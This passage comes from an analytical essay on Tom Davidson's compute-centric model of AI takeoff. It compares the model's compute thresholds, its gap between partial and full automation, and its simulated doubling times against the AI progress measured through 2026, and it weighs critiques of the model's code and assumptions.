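| 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 2.1 years | Mid-2028 | Around the end of 2028 |
| 1e36 | 6 OOMs | 4.3 years | Summer 2030 | Early 2031 |

In the first row, all cognitive work is easier to automate than Davidson thought. In the last row, he was right about the hardest work and wrong only about the first fifth to be automated. The gap between partial and full automation starts at the same time in both rows, but it is three times as long in the last.

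Davidson expected a wider gap if full automation required more compute. He would have guessed a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if it needed only 1e30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it needed 1e38 or more. One scenario in his summary pairs a requirement of 1e33 with a gap of 3, which puts the threshold for partial automation at 1e30. On his assumptions, an early start should usually mean a somewhat shorter span, close to the middle row.

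The case that AI crossed the threshold in 2026 depends mostly on well-specified office work, which suits AI unusually well. This is a reason to expect a longer gap between partial and full automation. If AI had instead become moderately good at everything, the rest of the work might be close behind. The best evidence for a shorter gap is the steep rise in freelance projects completed by AI during 2026, because many of them involve work that earlier models did badly.

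### Running the model with easier full automation

In 2023, Davidson reran the simulations for an easier task, with a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. The median date of full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median span fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. The 90th percentile of the span fell from 12.5 years to 6.1. For AI research alone, the median span fell only from 4.3 years to 3.7.

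These runs kept the original model's slow algorithmic progress, so combining the lower requirement with the measured rate would narrow the gap further. Full automation would also be very close, because at sixfold yearly progress effective compute would pass 1e31 within about three months. AI is weak at open-ended work, so a requirement that low is hard to believe if progress is that fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, tried more aggressive settings when the model came out. He lowered the requirement to 3e29 FLOP and the gap to 2 OOMs, and doubled the returns to software research. With these settings, the simulation projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, followed by runaway progress in mid-2028. The 2026 figure is close to the 26% of research and development that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, although the two measures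 differ.

His compute figures fit less well. If progress was sixfold a year, ordinary Claude models had passed 3e29 FLOP by 2026, yet they could not do all cognitive work. The dates fit better because two errors offset each other. Even with doubled returns, algorithms improve much more slowly in the simulation than they did in reality, but the simulated AI also needs much less effective compute than real AI. The near match for 2026 therefore only weakly supports his gap of 2 OOMs, because a higher compute requirement with faster progress could give the same share of automated research.

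### How the model ties easy tasks to hard ones

A critic on a public forum examined the simulation's code and found that it sets the difficulty of every task from just two numbers, the training requirement and the gap. The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Half of all tasks become automatable four steps below the requirement, 20% at seven steps below, 10% at eight and a half, and 5% at nine and a half.

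| Share of tasks | FLOP needed: Davidson's best guess | FLOP needed: harder finish, same 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e35 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1e31 | 3e30 |
| 5% | 4e30 | 3e29 |

In the last column, the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder and the 20% threshold stays where it was. The code stretches the whole scale, so it also makes the easiest tasks about 12 times easier. This brings wake-up forward by about two and a half years, although the scenario was meant to change only the hardest tasks. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the early milestones fixed, the span in this scenario rose from 8.6 years to about 11.

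Davidson, who commented on the critique before it appeared, defended the link. He argued that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% threshold, they probably are below it too. That is a reasonable general expectation, but it fails if, for example, language models can easily do the first fifth of the work and the rest needs a different and more expensive kind of training.

The critic also disputed Davidson's claim that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. The model produces this result when the gap is widened and nothing else changes. But an obstacle that slows the later tasks might also make human work in research harder to replace. When the critic changed both settings together and removed the option of giving AI longer to think, full automation came later and takeoff was slower.

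If Davidson's link does hold, the pace of early automation gives an estimate of the gap. Suppose GDPval's April 2026 result means AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks. The same conversion gives about 7% for autumn 2025, roughly seven months earlier. AI would have moved about two of the code's steps in that time, and at the same pace the seven steps to full automation would take about two years. At 1.4 OOMs a year, the gap would be 2.8 OOMs, a little narrower than Davidson's guess. The calculation relies on office tasks that suit AI, so it probably underestimates how far AI is from automating the rest.

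Other critics focused on what the model leaves out. Davidson called its omission of companies' incentives to invest "a significant weakness". He also agreed that delays in moving workers out of automated jobs would lengthen takeoff, but not by much, because most of the acceleration comes from AI research.

*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* argues that researchers working in parallel duplicate more effort than Davidson assumed. A larger penalty for this moves full automation in the best-guess scenario from 2040 to 2045. A commenter replied that the delay is only two or three years under faster settings, and that using AI to make every researcher twice as fast is not like hiring twice as many. The review's doubts about whether language models could reason abstractly now look mistaken, but its concern about a shortage of good data remains relevant. Davidson's current view is clear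 from the title of a September 2026 article, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*, listed in Forethought's *Tom Davidson*.

### Comparing the record with the model's final years

The reviewer also asked for early predictions that could test the model. The closest thing Davidson published is a table of median doubling times in the years before full automation. The table counts backwards from full automation, so using it doesn't require locating the 20% threshold.

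| Years before full automation | Algorithmic efficiency doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |
| Recent measurements | About 0.4 years | About 2.6 years | About 23 years |

Read literally, these indicators imply dates for full automation that differ by at least eight years. Sixfold yearly progress in algorithms falls between the last two rows of the simulation, about 1.4 years before full automation. Counting from December 2026, that suggests spring 2028. FLOP per dollar suggests almost five years, or late 2031. World output, growing at about 3% a year, suggests more than ten years, or after 2036.

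The algorithmic figure makes full automation look too close because Davidson's starting rate was too low. Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate is an average over several years ending in 2025, so the same comparison would already have put full automation 1.4 years away in 2024. Acceleration relative to the earlier pace is a better guide, and by that measure METR's estimate for Anthropic puts full automation about two years away. A weakness of this method is that it assumes AI's help builds up from a fast starting rate in the same way as from a slow one.

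Davidson's slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, show the size of this error. He expected algorithms to add about 0.8 OOMs a year while AI crossed the gap, twice the rate of the previous decade, because AI would be helping with the research. This was part of a total of 1.3 OOMs a year, which would cross a median gap of 3.5 OOMs in about three years. Ho and colleagues measured almost exactly 0.8 before AI was doing much research on its own. Effective compute was therefore already growing as fast as he expected it to during the crossing, before most of AI's help had arrived.

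FLOP per dollar suggests a later date because AI has sped up chip research much less than work on algorithms. The model treats the two as about equally easy to automate, so both accelerate together in its final years, but better chips take much longer than better algorithms to come into use.

World output is the least useful of the three, because the model leaves out the deployment delays that Davidson expected.

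Software can improve much faster than chips in the model, but this is not typical of its runs. If software continues to outpace chips in this way, full automation could arrive while chips are still getting only 30% more cost-effective a year and world output is still growing at about 3% a year.
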